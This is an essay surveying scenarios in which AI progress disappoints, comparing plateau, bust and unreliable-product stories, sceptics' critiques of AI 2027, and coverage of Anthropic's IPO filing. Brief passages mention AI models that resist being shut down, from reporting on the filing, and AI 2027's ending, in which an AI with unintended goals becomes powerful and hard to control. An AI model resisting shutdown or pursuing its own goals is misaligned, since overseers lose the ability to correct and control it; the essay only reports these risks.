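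The evidence about the models is now the most outdated. titotal noted that AI did well in routine mathematics contests but badly in the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, but in July of that year models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. False nuclear alarms, on the other hand, are a proven danger. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false.

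titotal gives no percentage but calls the story very unlikely. The public already distrusts technology companies, so a backlash would probably bring regulation long before the end, and only an extreme oligarchy could resist it. titotal nevertheless finds the story more plausible than the usual accounts of AI destroying humanity, because it requires much less capable AI and would work even if the AI meant well. But that compares only what each story requires of the technology. *Slopworld 2035* also requires voters, courts, insurers and the armed forces to fail one after another, which may be no easier.

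The story has slow progress and unreliable products but no investment bust. A crash might have prevented the disaster, because Vastum needed new money from investors to keep selling buildings at a loss.

### A ceiling on intelligence

*A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025) makes almost the opposite assumption. By spring 2027 in this scenario, AI agents are reliable and can work on long tasks, but about 4% of people are still better at solving difficult, unfamiliar problems. Further gains in that ability are small and very expensive. AI can therefore do most office jobs but can't speed up AI research enough to produce superintelligence.

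The story goes season by season from summer 2025 to the end of 2029 and then jumps to 2035. "ShutAI", a thinly disguised OpenAI, launches a social network full of AI-generated videos. The network learns from its users what will keep them watching. Employers gradually stop hiring. Reported unemployment in the United States reaches 10% in January 2028 and 25% by the end of 2029, when the economy is growing by 20% a year. The government pays every adult $1,000 a month. By 2035 most people spend their days on the network, and hardly anyone has children.

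There is no war or depression, and the worst cyberattack causes a two-day blackout. But this future is mundane only compared with superintelligence, and investors would be delighted with it. It counts as a plateau story because one important ability stops improving.

Several of the dated claims can now be checked.

| Claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 arrives in summer 2025 and GPT-6 just under a year later | GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and GPT-6 was in use by autumn 2026 |
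| Anthropic's November 2025 model passes 50% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles | Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 38%, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed 50% in December |
| OpenAI launches an AI-generated social network in winter 2025–26, and nearly one in six teenagers uses it or a copy by May | OpenAI launched its Sora video app in September 2025, but ordinary social media stayed dominant |
| Agents become about as reliable as people in summer 2026 | They didn't, judging by Epoch AI's tests on its own office work |
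| Hiring for office work falls by more than two-thirds by autumn 2026 | Hiring weakened, but by much less |

The story was mostly right about the next few product launches. But its plot depends most on AI becoming reliable before it becomes brilliant, and so far the reverse has happened. AI's recent mathematical proofs don't quite refute the story's ceiling on AI capabilities, because the story makes an exception for tasks whose answers can be checked. METR's findings are a bigger problem. In the story, AI still struggles to do AI research in 2027, but METR found that AI probably accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic.

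One of their arguments for a ceiling comes from astronomy. The Milky Way contains billions of planets that might support life, yet nobody has detected another civilisation. If civilisations usually built superintelligence, some of them should have spread across the galaxy by now. The writers suggest that perhaps most civilisations invent something that keeps them content at home. But the galaxy would look just as empty if life were extremely rare. Even if the argument is right, it gives no reason to expect progress to stop just below the level of the cleverest humans, or in 2027.

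### Depression and war

Yitz (2025), in *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, accepts most of *AI 2027*'s technical assumptions but imagines political events slowing AI down. In mid-2025 an escalating trade war drives down AI companies' share prices, and by the end of the year people are talking about a "Second Great Depression". Most AI companies shut down or nearly do. In late 2026 China invades Taiwan, and engineers at TSMC, the world's leading maker of advanced chips, destroy their own factory to keep it out of Chinese hands. Replacements will take more than four years to build. By the end of 2027 most new AI products bring only cosmetic improvements.

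Yitz also addresses the objection that AIs doing research could make up for the missing chips. In the story, a Chinese company runs thousands of copies of a model slightly better than its best human researcher. But the copies think so similarly that they are worth only about ten very fast colleagues, and research merely triples in speed. With hardly any new chips, that isn't enough to produce much better models.

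None of the political shocks happened on schedule. There was no depression in 2025, and China had not invaded Taiwan by early December 2026. The technical details have held up better. In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, mathematicians feel superfluous in late 2026, and AI can work for about a day before its performance breaks down. Both details are recognisable today, though some of the credit for them belongs to *AI 2027*.

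The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied that this could happen. It explained that a scenario built from the most likely events leaves out every shock that is individually unlikely, even if at least one of them will probably happen. In its example, a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening. If they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 66% (1 - 0.7^3), but the chance of all three, as in Yitz's story, would be less than 3% (0.3^3).

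Such shocks are not independent. A depression makes unrest more likely, so all three would happen together more often than this calculation implies, and the chance of avoiding all of them would also be higher. The point still matters for any detailed forecast. *AI 2027* describes a future without major interruptions, and its authors say their median date for advanced AI is later than their single most likely date, partly because of shocks.

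Some shocks would barely slow AI development. The AI Futures Project cites an estimate that tariffs could raise the cost of a data centre by 15% to 17%. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, an increase of that size amounts to five or six weeks of growth. Destroying TSMC's factory would be much more serious because it would stop most of that growth.

In a comment on Yitz's post, Vladimir Nesov describes how a similar result could come about without a war. By 2027, the largest training systems would cost about $100 billion each. If reinforcement learning had failed to produce reliable agents by then, developers would struggle to justify much bigger systems, and compute would grow only about as fast as chips improved. Recent progress has made that failure less likely.

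### Five endings for a bubble

*Thinking through an AI bubble*, by Bryan Alexander, who writes about the future of higher education, contains five sketches of the years after a crash, including the quiet recovery modelled on railways and fibre. In the harshest, "Extinction Event", OpenAI and Anthropic close or become marginal, and an AI winter begins. The United States falls into recession, but within a year investors' money is reviving growth in fields such as biotechnology and private spaceflight.

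In the other three sketches, AI's future depends on who keeps funding it. In "Governments Take Command", states fund AI as a strategic technology even though the public has lost interest, much as the US government has funded NASA. In "Tarnished Persistence", AI follows a path like bitcoin's, with scams, lawsuits and bursts of invention, while the industry slowly grows. In "The dragon's turn", President Trump abandons AI as a failure and Europe can't afford to take over, but China keeps investing and eventually leads the world.

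Alexander excludes artificial general intelligence, AI catastrophes and any successor to today's language models. None of the sketches depends on a war. They give no dates, figures or particular cause for the crash, so almost nothing could prove them wrong. Ed Zitron's *AI Bubble 2027* names conditions that would burst the bubble but also avoids a strict timeline. The World Economic Forum's bust timeline counts from an unspecified date, "T". Alexander expects reality to mix several of the five endings. "Extinction Event" now looks the least plausible, because Anthropic's many paying customers would have to leave along with its investors.

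### Farms and museums in 2026

The stories from 2026 are shorter and deal with much smaller problems. The American Alliance of Museums' *AI Futures* includes "The Muddled Middle", an exchange of text messages between two museum workers in July 2028. One has spent six hours correcting an AI-written annual report that includes made-up events. Their museums let AI take over social media and audience research, then lost access when the free accounts ended, and nobody remembers how to do the research by hand. But one worker has used a health app to understand an illness that had puzzled a doctor.

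Elizabeth Merritt, who wrote the exchange, considers it the most plausible of three futures for museums. It shows how an institution can become dependent on AI without deciding to. Each choice saves a little money, and the cost of dependence becomes clear only when the price rises. Merritt's evidence is that few museums have planned for this, and only 9% of those in a 2025 poll had a written AI policy.

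Merritt's darker story, *A Letter from the Frontlines of the AI-pocalypse* (2026), requires much bigger events. In it, an artist has sent out more than 500 job applications in a month and shares a water ration with three roommates because a data centre is draining the reservoir. Merritt suggests afterwards that AI itself might then collapse, either financially or because models trained on AI-generated text get steadily worse. The second cause is doubtful, because AI-generated text was already common online when OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling faster in 2026.

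The most detailed account of work with unreliable AI is the short story *Warranty Void If Regenerated*, which Stwerner wrote using Anthropic's Claude and posted in March 2026. In the story, anyone can create software by describing it, so Tom Hartmann, a former tractor technician in rural Wisconsin, earns a living by finding out why farmers' programs have gone wrong.

One farmer loses $25,000 by harvesting a cabbage field four days early on her program's recommendation. The program estimates the cabbages' size partly from a weather service's models, which the service has recalibrated. The change improved the forecasts but made the program overestimate the cabbages' maturity by about two days. Hartmann charges $180 to make the program pause for a check after any such change. The farmer refuses to pay $400 a month for regular monitoring, although it would be worth the money if it prevented one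 such loss every five years.

The program had also saved her about $40,000 over the summer, so she was $15,000 better off despite the failure. That is a believable picture of AI that disappoints people who keep using it. The trouble in *Warranty Void If Regenerated* comes from vague instructions and from connections between programs that nobody designed, even though the models keep improving. Another farmer has 40 programs, and an update to the one that plans cattle feed makes another program sell his milk 8% too cheaply. A better model might catch more of these mistakes, but it still couldn't know about a patch of clay that a third farmer has never mentioned to anyone.

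Citrini Research's scenario, in which AI works too well, became far better known. It is written as a memo from June 2028 (Desmarais, 2026). Literary Hub's *this week the stock market lost 200 billion over a short story* attributes part of its impact to fictional details such as invented charts and headlines. A detail such as a museum losing a subscription is unlikely to frighten traders in the same way.

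### How the plots compare

| Story | What disappoints | What drives the plot | Biggest shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Slopworld 2035* | Products, and progress in most fields | Investors' need for results | Nuclear war |
| Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues | Ability to solve hard, new problems | A ceiling on intelligence | 25% unemployment |
| Yitz | Progress in general, after 2026 | Loss of money and chips | Depression and the invasion of Taiwan |
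| *Thinking through an AI bubble* | Investments | Governments' and investors' choices after a crash | Recession, in one version |
| American Alliance of Museums | Products | Small savings without a plan | None |
| *Warranty Void If Regenerated* | Products | Vague instructions and changing data | A bad cabbage harvest |

The longer stories cover more years but need larger events to sustain the plot. The war in Yitz's story explains why progress stops, so the plateau depends on it. The nuclear war in *Slopworld 2035* explains much less. titotal's argument about investors and experts would be just as strong if the story had ended with ugly buildings, more frequent blackouts and too few competent engineers.

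The stories with the smallest shocks give ordinary work the most attention. Yitz mentions programmers, game developers and mathematicians mainly to show how capable AI has become. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues follow hiring closely but rarely show anyone doing a job. The museum messages and the farm story describe who checks the output, what the checking costs and which skills people lose, though each covers only one day.

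Institutions get less attention. titotal shows how weak liability rules let bad products spread, and Alexander considers what governments might do after a crash. None of these writers follows a school, bank or tax office through several years in which the best AI hardly changes, although most people would experience a plateau this way.

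## Why few detailed accounts of disappointing AI exist

Short accounts of disappointing AI are easy to find. Five sets of scenarios, two from the British government and one each from the OECD, the World Economic Forum and the Centre for Future Generations, contain 23 scenarios. AI progress stalls or slows in eight of them, though it nearly stops in only three (AI Disappoints, Plateau and Progress Stalls). Five sets are a small sample, and the usual way of building a set almost guarantees that it will include a scenario with little AI progress. Economists and financial firms have also written at least half a dozen accounts of an investment bust.

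There are far fewer long, dated narratives that follow the technology, institutions and people's daily lives through several disappointing years. *Slopworld 2035* comes closest, but it ends in a nuclear war. Plateau has dates and companies, but the Centre deliberately left out most day-to-day disruption and most changes in particular industries. The farm and museum stories cover very little time.

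Few people write long, dated narratives about fast progress either. *AI 2027* drew on tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 experts, as a commenter on the AI Futures blog notes, and most writers could not organise that. Individual authors wrote three long stories in 2025 in which AI falls short in some way, so fast-progress narratives are only modestly more numerous, though they seem to get much more attention.

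### Who writes and who pays

A long scenario takes months to write, so most authors need a strong reason to start. Many of them expect AI to bring great danger or great benefit. The Centre for Future Generations considered a factor for its scenarios only if it could alter high-stakes decisions, such as redirecting billions in investment or reshaping international agreements. By that test, a town hall's trouble with an error-prone AI assistant would not qualify. The Centre's outside experts included two members of the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, and Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development.

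The Centre also excluded experts with direct ties to industry, to keep commercial interests out. That was reasonable, but the team may have missed some knowledge of how products fail in daily use. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that the people who built the systems were more aware of their weaknesses than the officials who relied on them.

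People interested in AI's dangers can also write about disappointment, as the same team did in *Plateau*. titotal wrote *Slopworld 2035* partly because of another strong motive, annoyance at stories about superintelligence. Someone who calmly expects AI to become a decent office tool has less reason to spend months describing that future.

Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, sociologists who study expectations about technology, argued in 1998 that a promise about a technology becomes a requirement once enough people accept it. Laboratories, companies and governments then feel they must act on it or fall behind. People therefore use statements about the future to attract money, staff and allies, and a forecast of modest usefulness attracts little money and few people.

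Charitable funders of AI safety work often choose projects by how much is at stake, how few others work on the problem and how much extra money would help. A detailed account of an AI plateau scores low on the first criterion but high on the second, so these criteria don't rule out funding one. The best evidence of a bias against such accounts would be a list of rejected proposals, which funders rarely publish.

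Governments are an exception, because their departments have to plan for ordinary years as well as dramatic ones. Finance is a bigger exception. Investors who expect a crash can sell shares or buy insurance against losses, so research firms can charge for detailed pessimistic analysis. A school that expects its AI tutor to stay mediocre can't profit from that knowledge in a similar way. This difference helps to explain why the investment bust is the best documented of the three kinds of disappointment.

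### The missing climax

A bust is also easier to turn into a plot than a plateau is. Prices rise, a lender refuses to renew a loan, and companies start to fail. A plateau begins with a new model that is hardly better than the last one, and for many months nobody can be sure that the lack of progress matters.

Authors often solve this problem by adding a larger event, such as the invasion of Taiwan in Yitz's story or the last big training run in Plateau. Such events may also make a story more believable than it should be. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. A second group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together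 can't be more likely than either one. Similarly, a plateau caused by a war can seem more plausible than a plateau from any cause, even though it also requires the war to happen.

Good writers can hold readers' interest without a catastrophe. Tracy Kidder's Pulitzer-winning *The Soul of a New Machine* (1981) follows engineers at Data General as they build a minicomputer, and its suspense comes from deadlines and office rivalries. *Warranty Void If Regenerated* similarly builds tension around a cabbage harvest. A story about a multi-year plateau could use contract renewals, budget rounds and the retirement of the last clerk who can do the job by hand. But writing one requires detailed knowledge of a particular workplace, which is harder to acquire than a general idea of how wars start.

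### What readers and reporters pass on

Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman (2012) studied which of almost 7,000 *New York Times* articles readers emailed most. Articles that provoked awe, anger or anxiety were more likely to reach the most-emailed list, and sad articles were less likely to. Disappointment is probably closer to sadness than to anger. But practical usefulness helped about as much as awe, so an account that helped managers decide which checks to keep might still find readers.

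Coverage of Anthropic's stock market listing shows how reporters choose among risks, because they worked from the same document. On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which describes the company to potential investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, picked five risks from about 94 pages, and the headline named extinction, the Pentagon and the chief executive's reputation. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, began with threats to humanity and models that resist being shut down, and mentioned falling demand near the end. Before the filing was public, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* gave a mock list of risks that began with the collapse of civilisation.

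After a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Readers of these articles might instead assume that the filing is mostly about catastrophe. Still, reporters had a good reason to focus on the warning about human extinction, which is news because hardly any company gives one, while almost every company warns that it could lose customers.

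Ordinary commercial trouble sometimes makes the news. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported in June that customers were starting to worry about the cost of AI. The consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and found that 40% had cut costs by less than 10% with AI. Even this article included a striking anecdote about a company that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month.

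Specific details can also lead readers to overlook an author's doubts. In a comment thread on the AI Futures blog, a member of the project explains that the authors' median forecasts were all later than 2027, with one at 2028 and another at 2030 or 2032. A critic replies that the year 2027 has become the project's "claim to fame" anyway. Anyone writing a plateau scenario would face the same problem, and their chosen year would be less exciting to readers.

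### Low cases that age quickly

AI can advance fast enough to make a slow-progress scenario look wrong before anyone reads it. The Centre for Future Generations took eight months to complete its scenarios, and acknowledges that one or two months of AI development can substantially change the projected path. If time horizons double every four months, they quadruple over eight. The OECD's Progress Stalls scenario was out of date almost as soon as it appeared.

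Accounts of fast progress go out of date too, but while progress is fast, their boldest claims are usually about years that haven't arrived yet. If models stopped improving for two years, those accounts would go out of date sooner, and people writing about slow progress would have plenty of time to revise their work.

An author can avoid the problem by leaving out calendar dates, as Donovan and Alexander did, but then the account is hard to disprove. It is better to start from what AI can do on the day of publication and give dates to all later events. If progress continues, the author then only has to move the start of the stall.

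### Disappointment as a legal requirement

Companies that sell shares to the American public must describe the main risks to investors. Anthropic's list of risk factors is 69,800 words long, more than four times the length of Meta's, according to Mills. Chakravorti (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the list takes up about 30% of Anthropic's filing. The finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common.

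Anthropic is fairly specific about what could happen if demand fell. The table pairs four of the hazards Mills reports with questions an author would have to answer to turn them into a scenario.

| Hazard in Anthropic's filing | What a scenario would have to add |
|---|---|
| Customers can reduce their usage fairly quickly | Who leaves first, why, and what they use instead |
| Some contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand | What the company cuts in order to pay |
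| Missing certain obligations could trigger defaults elsewhere | Whether lenders renegotiate or demand their money |
| Overestimated demand would leave expensive equipment underused | Who rents the spare capacity, and at what price |

Put in order, these hazards nearly make a scenario of an investment bust. Customers leave, the bills stay the same, a missed payment lets other lenders demand early repayment, and the company loses the computing power it needs to serve its remaining customers. But the filing lists the hazards separately, without dates or probabilities.

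Most of the warnings about the pace of progress that commentators picked out from Anthropic's IPO filing concern progress that is too fast. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO statement*, quotes the company's admission that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. Mills quotes a warning that capabilities could advance faster than safety measures. The closest to a warning about slow progress is Mowshowitz's point from the filing that Anthropic's central plan is for its AI to help build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. But that is a risk of falling behind, and a plateau would hold back the rivals too. In a plateau, the damage would more likely come from cheap open-weight models catching up.

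Unreliable products get less attention than their effects on customers justify. Chakravorti finds that Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI only once in its filing, in passing, and never mentions deskilling, the loss of skills that people stop practising. The company does acknowledge that human oversight can fail under pressure to raise productivity. Chakravorti attributes the limited coverage to Anthropic including harms only as possible costs to itself. If a clinic's doctors get worse at spotting tumours because they rely on software, the patients suffer first, and the software company's shareholders may never pay anything.

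Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a second statement about the costs to everyone else, including who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. Chakravorti created a register of AI harms that would help with such a statement, so the proposal is partly an argument for the register. It is still a good proposal, because the answers would give scenario writers many of the details about daily work that they now have to invent.

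The law encourages companies to list risks without explaining how one might lead to another. A company that leaves out an important risk may be sued if its shares fall, while adding another warning takes little effort. A connected account of failure would be riskier than a list, because investors could treat it as a forecast and lawyers could quote it later. Chakravorti reports that Anthropic tells investors its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation".

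### The innocent explanation

Authors may think that disappointing futures are unlikely, or that preparing for them matters less. The project member on the AI Futures blog says the group's top priority is being correct, ahead of presenting its ideas engagingly to a wide audience. Someone with those priorities who expects rapid progress should mostly write about it.

The appliedAI Institute estimates a 5% chance of a plateau and a 45% chance of an acceleration. If an author could write about only one of them, an account of the plateau would have to be nine times as useful if it came true as an account of the acceleration would be if that came true, to be equally worth writing. It would probably be less useful, because people have more time to adapt when technology changes slowly.

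This calculation leaves out what has already been written. A tenth detailed account of an acceleration would probably teach readers much less than a first good account of a plateau. Even so, a plateau's low probability is a good reason for most authors to ignore it, and may well explain more of the scarcity than the search for drama does.

Low probability is a poor explanation for the scarcity of stories about a slowdown or about products that stay unreliable for years, because both are much more likely than a plateau. The scarcity of stories about unreliable products has a different innocent explanation. Such products already exist, so reporters, courts and researchers can document real failures, and Chakravorti's register has 103 entries. But a hospital can't learn from a record of past failures what ten more years of checking AI's work would do to its staff.

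The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 was a small test of whether authors write about the futures they find likely. Many commentators concluded that AI was reaching a plateau, but they mainly wrote essays about what was wrong with the technology. They can't have chosen essays over stories because they thought a plateau was unlikely. The three longest stories of disappointment had all appeared months before the launch.

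## Why sceptics of AI progress write critiques instead of scenarios

Sceptics of AI progress have had an open invitation to write scenarios since April 2025, when Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a scenario with specific dates in which AI takes over AI research. They asked readers to "debate and counter this scenario" and planned to pay thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives. They wanted others to commit to predictions too, so that everyone could check years later who had been right. In a round-up a few weeks later, the AI Futures Project answered six written critiques but had only one alternative scenario to discuss, Yitz's timeline of depression and war.

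### Marcus, Lunt and Zitron

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus welcomes the attempt to make people take AI's dangers seriously but calls the result a work of fiction. He complains that Kokotajlo and colleagues predict, without arguing for it, that superhuman AI will have a bigger impact than the Industrial Revolution. Each new model in the story is far better than the last, with little explanation of how anyone built it. The story also relies on AI-generated training data. Marcus points out that such data works well in mathematics and programming, but that nobody knows how to produce reliable data on what a 30% tariff would do to the world economy.

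Marcus doubted AI 2027's claim that AI would be "great" at helping with AI research by the end of 2025, and he was largely right. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, concluded that AI was helping a lot with coding but less with the rest of the research. The delay was short, however. METR found that, by October 2026, AI probably accounted for most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress.

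The programmer Taylor Lunt came closer to accepting the invitation with *My AI Predictions for 2027* (Lunt, 2025), which lists about 20 predictions for the end of 2027, mostly about what won't happen. Lunt predicts that AI won't fully automate AI research or substantially speed up software projects, and that most people will agree that language models have reached a plateau. Lunt's main reason is that these models are good at "shallow" thinking, such as recalling facts and following steps, but bad at the "deep" thinking that finds new connections. A model passes information in one direction through a fixed number of layers, outputs a fragment of text and starts again, which Lunt compares to solving a problem while losing your memory every ten seconds.

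Lunt admits to guessing from experience. The prediction that AI would not be meaningfully improving itself still has a year to go, but METR's finding about Anthropic already counts against it. Lunt was right that AI would work unsupervised for much longer stretches.

Ed Zitron, a technology columnist, writes mainly about an investment bust. His newsletter reportedly has 80,000 subscribers, according to The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026). In August 2025 he wrote *AI Bubble 2027*, whose title answers *AI 2027*, but he explained that he would set out conditions for a collapse instead of a strict timeline. He listed seven:

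- Nvidia's growth slows.
- Funding for AI companies starts to dry up.
- OpenAI or Anthropic collapses.
- At least one of the biggest technology companies stops its heavy spending on AI.
- AI start-ups begin to fail.
- The data-centre company CoreWeave fails.
- OpenAI's huge data-centre project in Abilene, Texas, falls through, or OpenAI can't pay for it.

Zitron gave a loose time frame, describing what could happen in the next 18 months, or until about February 2027. By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were still in business and the biggest technology companies were spending more than ever, though CoreWeave's bonds had fallen to distressed prices. Zitron had also thought it nearly impossible for either developer to go public, but Anthropic did so in November on a record scale.

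### Who has to prove what

When Marcus objects to the comparison with the Industrial Revolution, he is applying the old rule of debate that people who make a claim have to support it. A critic who says only that Kokotajlo and colleagues haven't proved their case doesn't have to offer an alternative.

The rule doesn't protect a critic who also predicts what will happen instead. In the summer of 2024, Zitron wrote that generative AI "cannot do much more than it is currently doing". That is a forecast, and it needs as much support as a forecast of rapid progress. It arguably needed more, because AI had been improving quickly for years and stopping would have broken the trend. Lunt accepted the obligation, reasoning that nobody can gloat about a correct prediction unless they published it first.

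The burden of proof is also little help to people who have to make decisions. A college considering a new four-year programming degree has to act on some view of 2030, even if neither side has proved anything about it.

### Long stories and many paths

Sceptics often object that every added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. If a story needs ten independent steps and each has an 80% chance, the whole story has only an 11% chance (0.8^10). Lunt applies this to the 193 pages of research behind *AI 2027*, arguing that each step in the reasoning adds uncertainty. One step is estimating the time needed to get from an AI that codes better than any human to one that does all AI research better. The research gives four possibilities chances of 15%, 25%, 30% and 30%, with delays of zero, two, five and five years respectively at a human pace. Lunt found little basis for those numbers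 beyond intuition.

Marcus supposes that the story's darker ending needs eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance, and multiplies these to get about one in 26 billion. But he chose the 5% for illustration, and the result depends almost entirely on it. At 50% each, the chance is one in 256, and at 80% it is 17%.

The steps aren't independent either, because an AI that writes excellent code makes the next advance in AI research more likely. In the ten-step example, if the first step has an 80% chance and each later step has a 97% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 61% instead of 11%.

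Sceptics' stories face the same difficulty. The seven conditions for the collapse Zitron describes are linked too. If OpenAI ran out of money, CoreWeave would lose a major customer and investors would be less willing to fund start-ups. Treating the conditions as independent, with a 50% chance each, would unfairly put the chance of all seven coming true below 1%.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, concedes part of the objection in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). The team tried to choose what it thought most likely on broad questions such as timing, but then had to fill in details it considered improbable. Lifland thinks the team gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the story's AI ends up with. The warning could still be right if those goals are wrong, since an AI with different goals might be just as dangerous. Marcus's multiplication therefore counts against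 the exact story much more than against the general claim that AI could soon become very powerful and hard to control.

The argument from many paths is that AI progress could disappoint for many reasons, so a sceptic who describes only one makes disappointment look less likely than it is. If there are five independent causes and each has a 6% chance, the chance of at least one is 27% (1 - 0.94^5). A scenario about one of them, such as a chip shortage, would cover only 6 of those 27 percentage points.

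This works well for an investment bust, which any one of several triggers could start, and fairly well for a slowdown. It doesn't work for a capability plateau, which would need several things to go wrong together, so predicting one means making the kind of claim that Marcus criticises.

Even where the argument works, it isn't a good reason to avoid writing scenarios. An author can tell the 6% story and give the 27% figure alongside it, or write several short stories, as *Thinking through an AI bubble* does with its five endings.

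### Planning without a forecast

Some sceptics think governments should prepare for surprises instead of planning for one particular future. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually like earlier technologies, recommend policies that make society more resilient whichever forecast turns out to be right. Requiring companies to report serious AI failures is a good example, since regulators could use the reports whether progress sped up or stopped.

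But resilience costs money, and deciding how much to buy requires at least a rough forecast. Suppose a hospital pays £1 million a year for enough trained staff to run its appointments by hand, and losing its AI supplier without them would cost £20 million. The staff are worth paying for if the supplier has more than a 5% chance of failing in a given year. So the hospital needs some idea of how likely a bust is, though not when it would happen. A scenario could also show which staff it would need first.

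### What sceptics gain from writing

titotal, who wrote *Slopworld 2035*, remarks that people who promote powerful AI have money or fear of the apocalypse to motivate them, while sceptics have little incentive to write about AI in depth. This explains why a moderately sceptical engineer might never write anything long. It can't explain Zitron, who has published several hundred thousand words on the subject, some of them for paying subscribers.

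A sceptical columnist has good reasons to prefer critiques. Every failed product is material for a new article, and readers don't expect the columnist to say what will happen in March 2028. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who says that strong opinions without any doubt are the surest way to attract a following. A careful scenario full of probabilities would likely attract fewer readers.

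Marcus also suspects that stories about imminent superintelligence help AI companies raise money and encourage a race between the United States and China. Someone who believes this might avoid such stories, but a story in which AI disappoints its investors would be unlikely to help OpenAI raise money.

### Do critics owe a scenario?

Kokotajlo has asked individual critics to write their own scenarios, which led to an argument online. One participant objected that writing a whole scenario is a lot of work to settle a disagreement about one part of a story. Another compared Kokotajlo to someone who redecorates a long-neglected shared room and then hears complaints from people who never helped. A third replied that a person with an allergy can reasonably object to the new potted plants without offering to redecorate. There was also a worry that pressure to write scenarios would drive useful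 critics away, though nobody had evidence that it had.

The stronger argument is that sceptics have no obligation to write scenarios, because a critic who finds a real mistake has already helped. Steve Newman, for instance, pointed out that *AI 2027* assumes AI research will become roughly 250 times faster, which is possible only if almost every part of the work speeds up that much. The AI Futures Project endorsed a reply that AI better than the best human researchers could do all the human parts, so the serious bottleneck would be compute. The exchange narrowed the disagreement to how much more a brilliant researcher could learn from the same number of chips, and neither side needed to write a new scenario.

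Betting against a scenario takes even less effort than writing a critique. The researcher Jan Kulveit agreed to pay the project $800 if *AI 2027* proves as accurate as Kokotajlo's earlier forecast from 2021, and to receive $100 if it doesn't. Those odds are worth accepting only for someone at least 89% confident of winning. A bet shows how sure someone is that a forecast is wrong, but not what they expect to happen instead.

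Scenarios are better than critiques at exposing claims that don't fit together. The Argument finds an example in Zitron's work. He says AI companies are building far more data centres than they can use, and also that many planned data centres are late or cancelled. Both could be true, but the delays would reduce the glut. Someone writing a scenario for 2027 would have to decide how many data centres open and who rents them.

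Lunt's list has a similar gap. Lunt predicts that AI will work alone for much longer stretches but won't make software projects much faster. Both could be true if people spent the time they saved checking the AI's work, but Lunt doesn't say so.

The Argument also suggests two better premises for a bust scenario. American software developers and testers together earn about $250 billion a year, so even a tool that made all of them more productive might not justify the planned construction. And OpenAI seems to replace its models before they have earned back the cost of training them, because it has to keep up with its competitors.

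### Zitron's record

Critiques are harder to score than dated scenarios, but they often contain predictions. In 2026 Luu, a programmer who had earlier reviewed the track records of well-known futurists, reviewed Zitron's. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions without asking for good or bad ones, read or skimmed the original posts, and removed predictions that were untestable or almost certain to come true. Luu found nearly all the rest wrong and thought the reasoning was as poor as the results.

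| Zitron's claim | What happened, according to Luu |
|---|---|
| Meta is "kind of a dying company" (November 2024) | Revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026 |
| Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot is absurd | Gemini had 750 million by the deadline |
| Cursor, which makes AI coding software, has no realistic buyer | It sold for $60 billion |
| AI can't improve on 2024 because it won't make fewer factual errors | Models kept improving, partly because agents learned to test their own code |
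| OpenAI will either collapse or raise a lot more money | It raised the money, but Luu didn't score this because one or the other was nearly certain |

Some of Zitron's calculations also contain basic errors. Luu cites the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who checked a spreadsheet in which Zitron questioned Anthropic's reported revenue. Zitron had counted the first ten days of March twice and treated two months in the autumn as one. The discrepancy disappeared once Lee corrected the dates.

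Luu's review has weaknesses. One person did all the scoring, ChatGPT may have picked the most striking claims, and Luu expects the post to contain several mistakes. A reader has already found one, where Luu took a prediction about GPT-4.5 to be about GPT-5. But the failures in the table are too clear for small errors to overturn them.

Zitron's confidence makes his record worse. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 99% chance to each of ten predictions and gets three wrong scores 0.29, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Zitron rarely gives percentages, but he wrote that Google should fire its chief executive over the Gemini target, which suggests he was very sure.

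Zitron's defenders reply that critics attack his style and ignore his points, that he never made the claims in question, or that AI's promoters have been wrong too. Luu answers that many critics did address his points, that the posts are still online, and that other people's mistakes don't make Zitron right. The best defence is that he is early, which is reasonable for a bust, since AI's finances are under real strain and people can be right that there is a bubble but years off about when it will end. That defence can't excuse his claim in January 2026 that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago", which Epoch AI's capabilities index contradicts.

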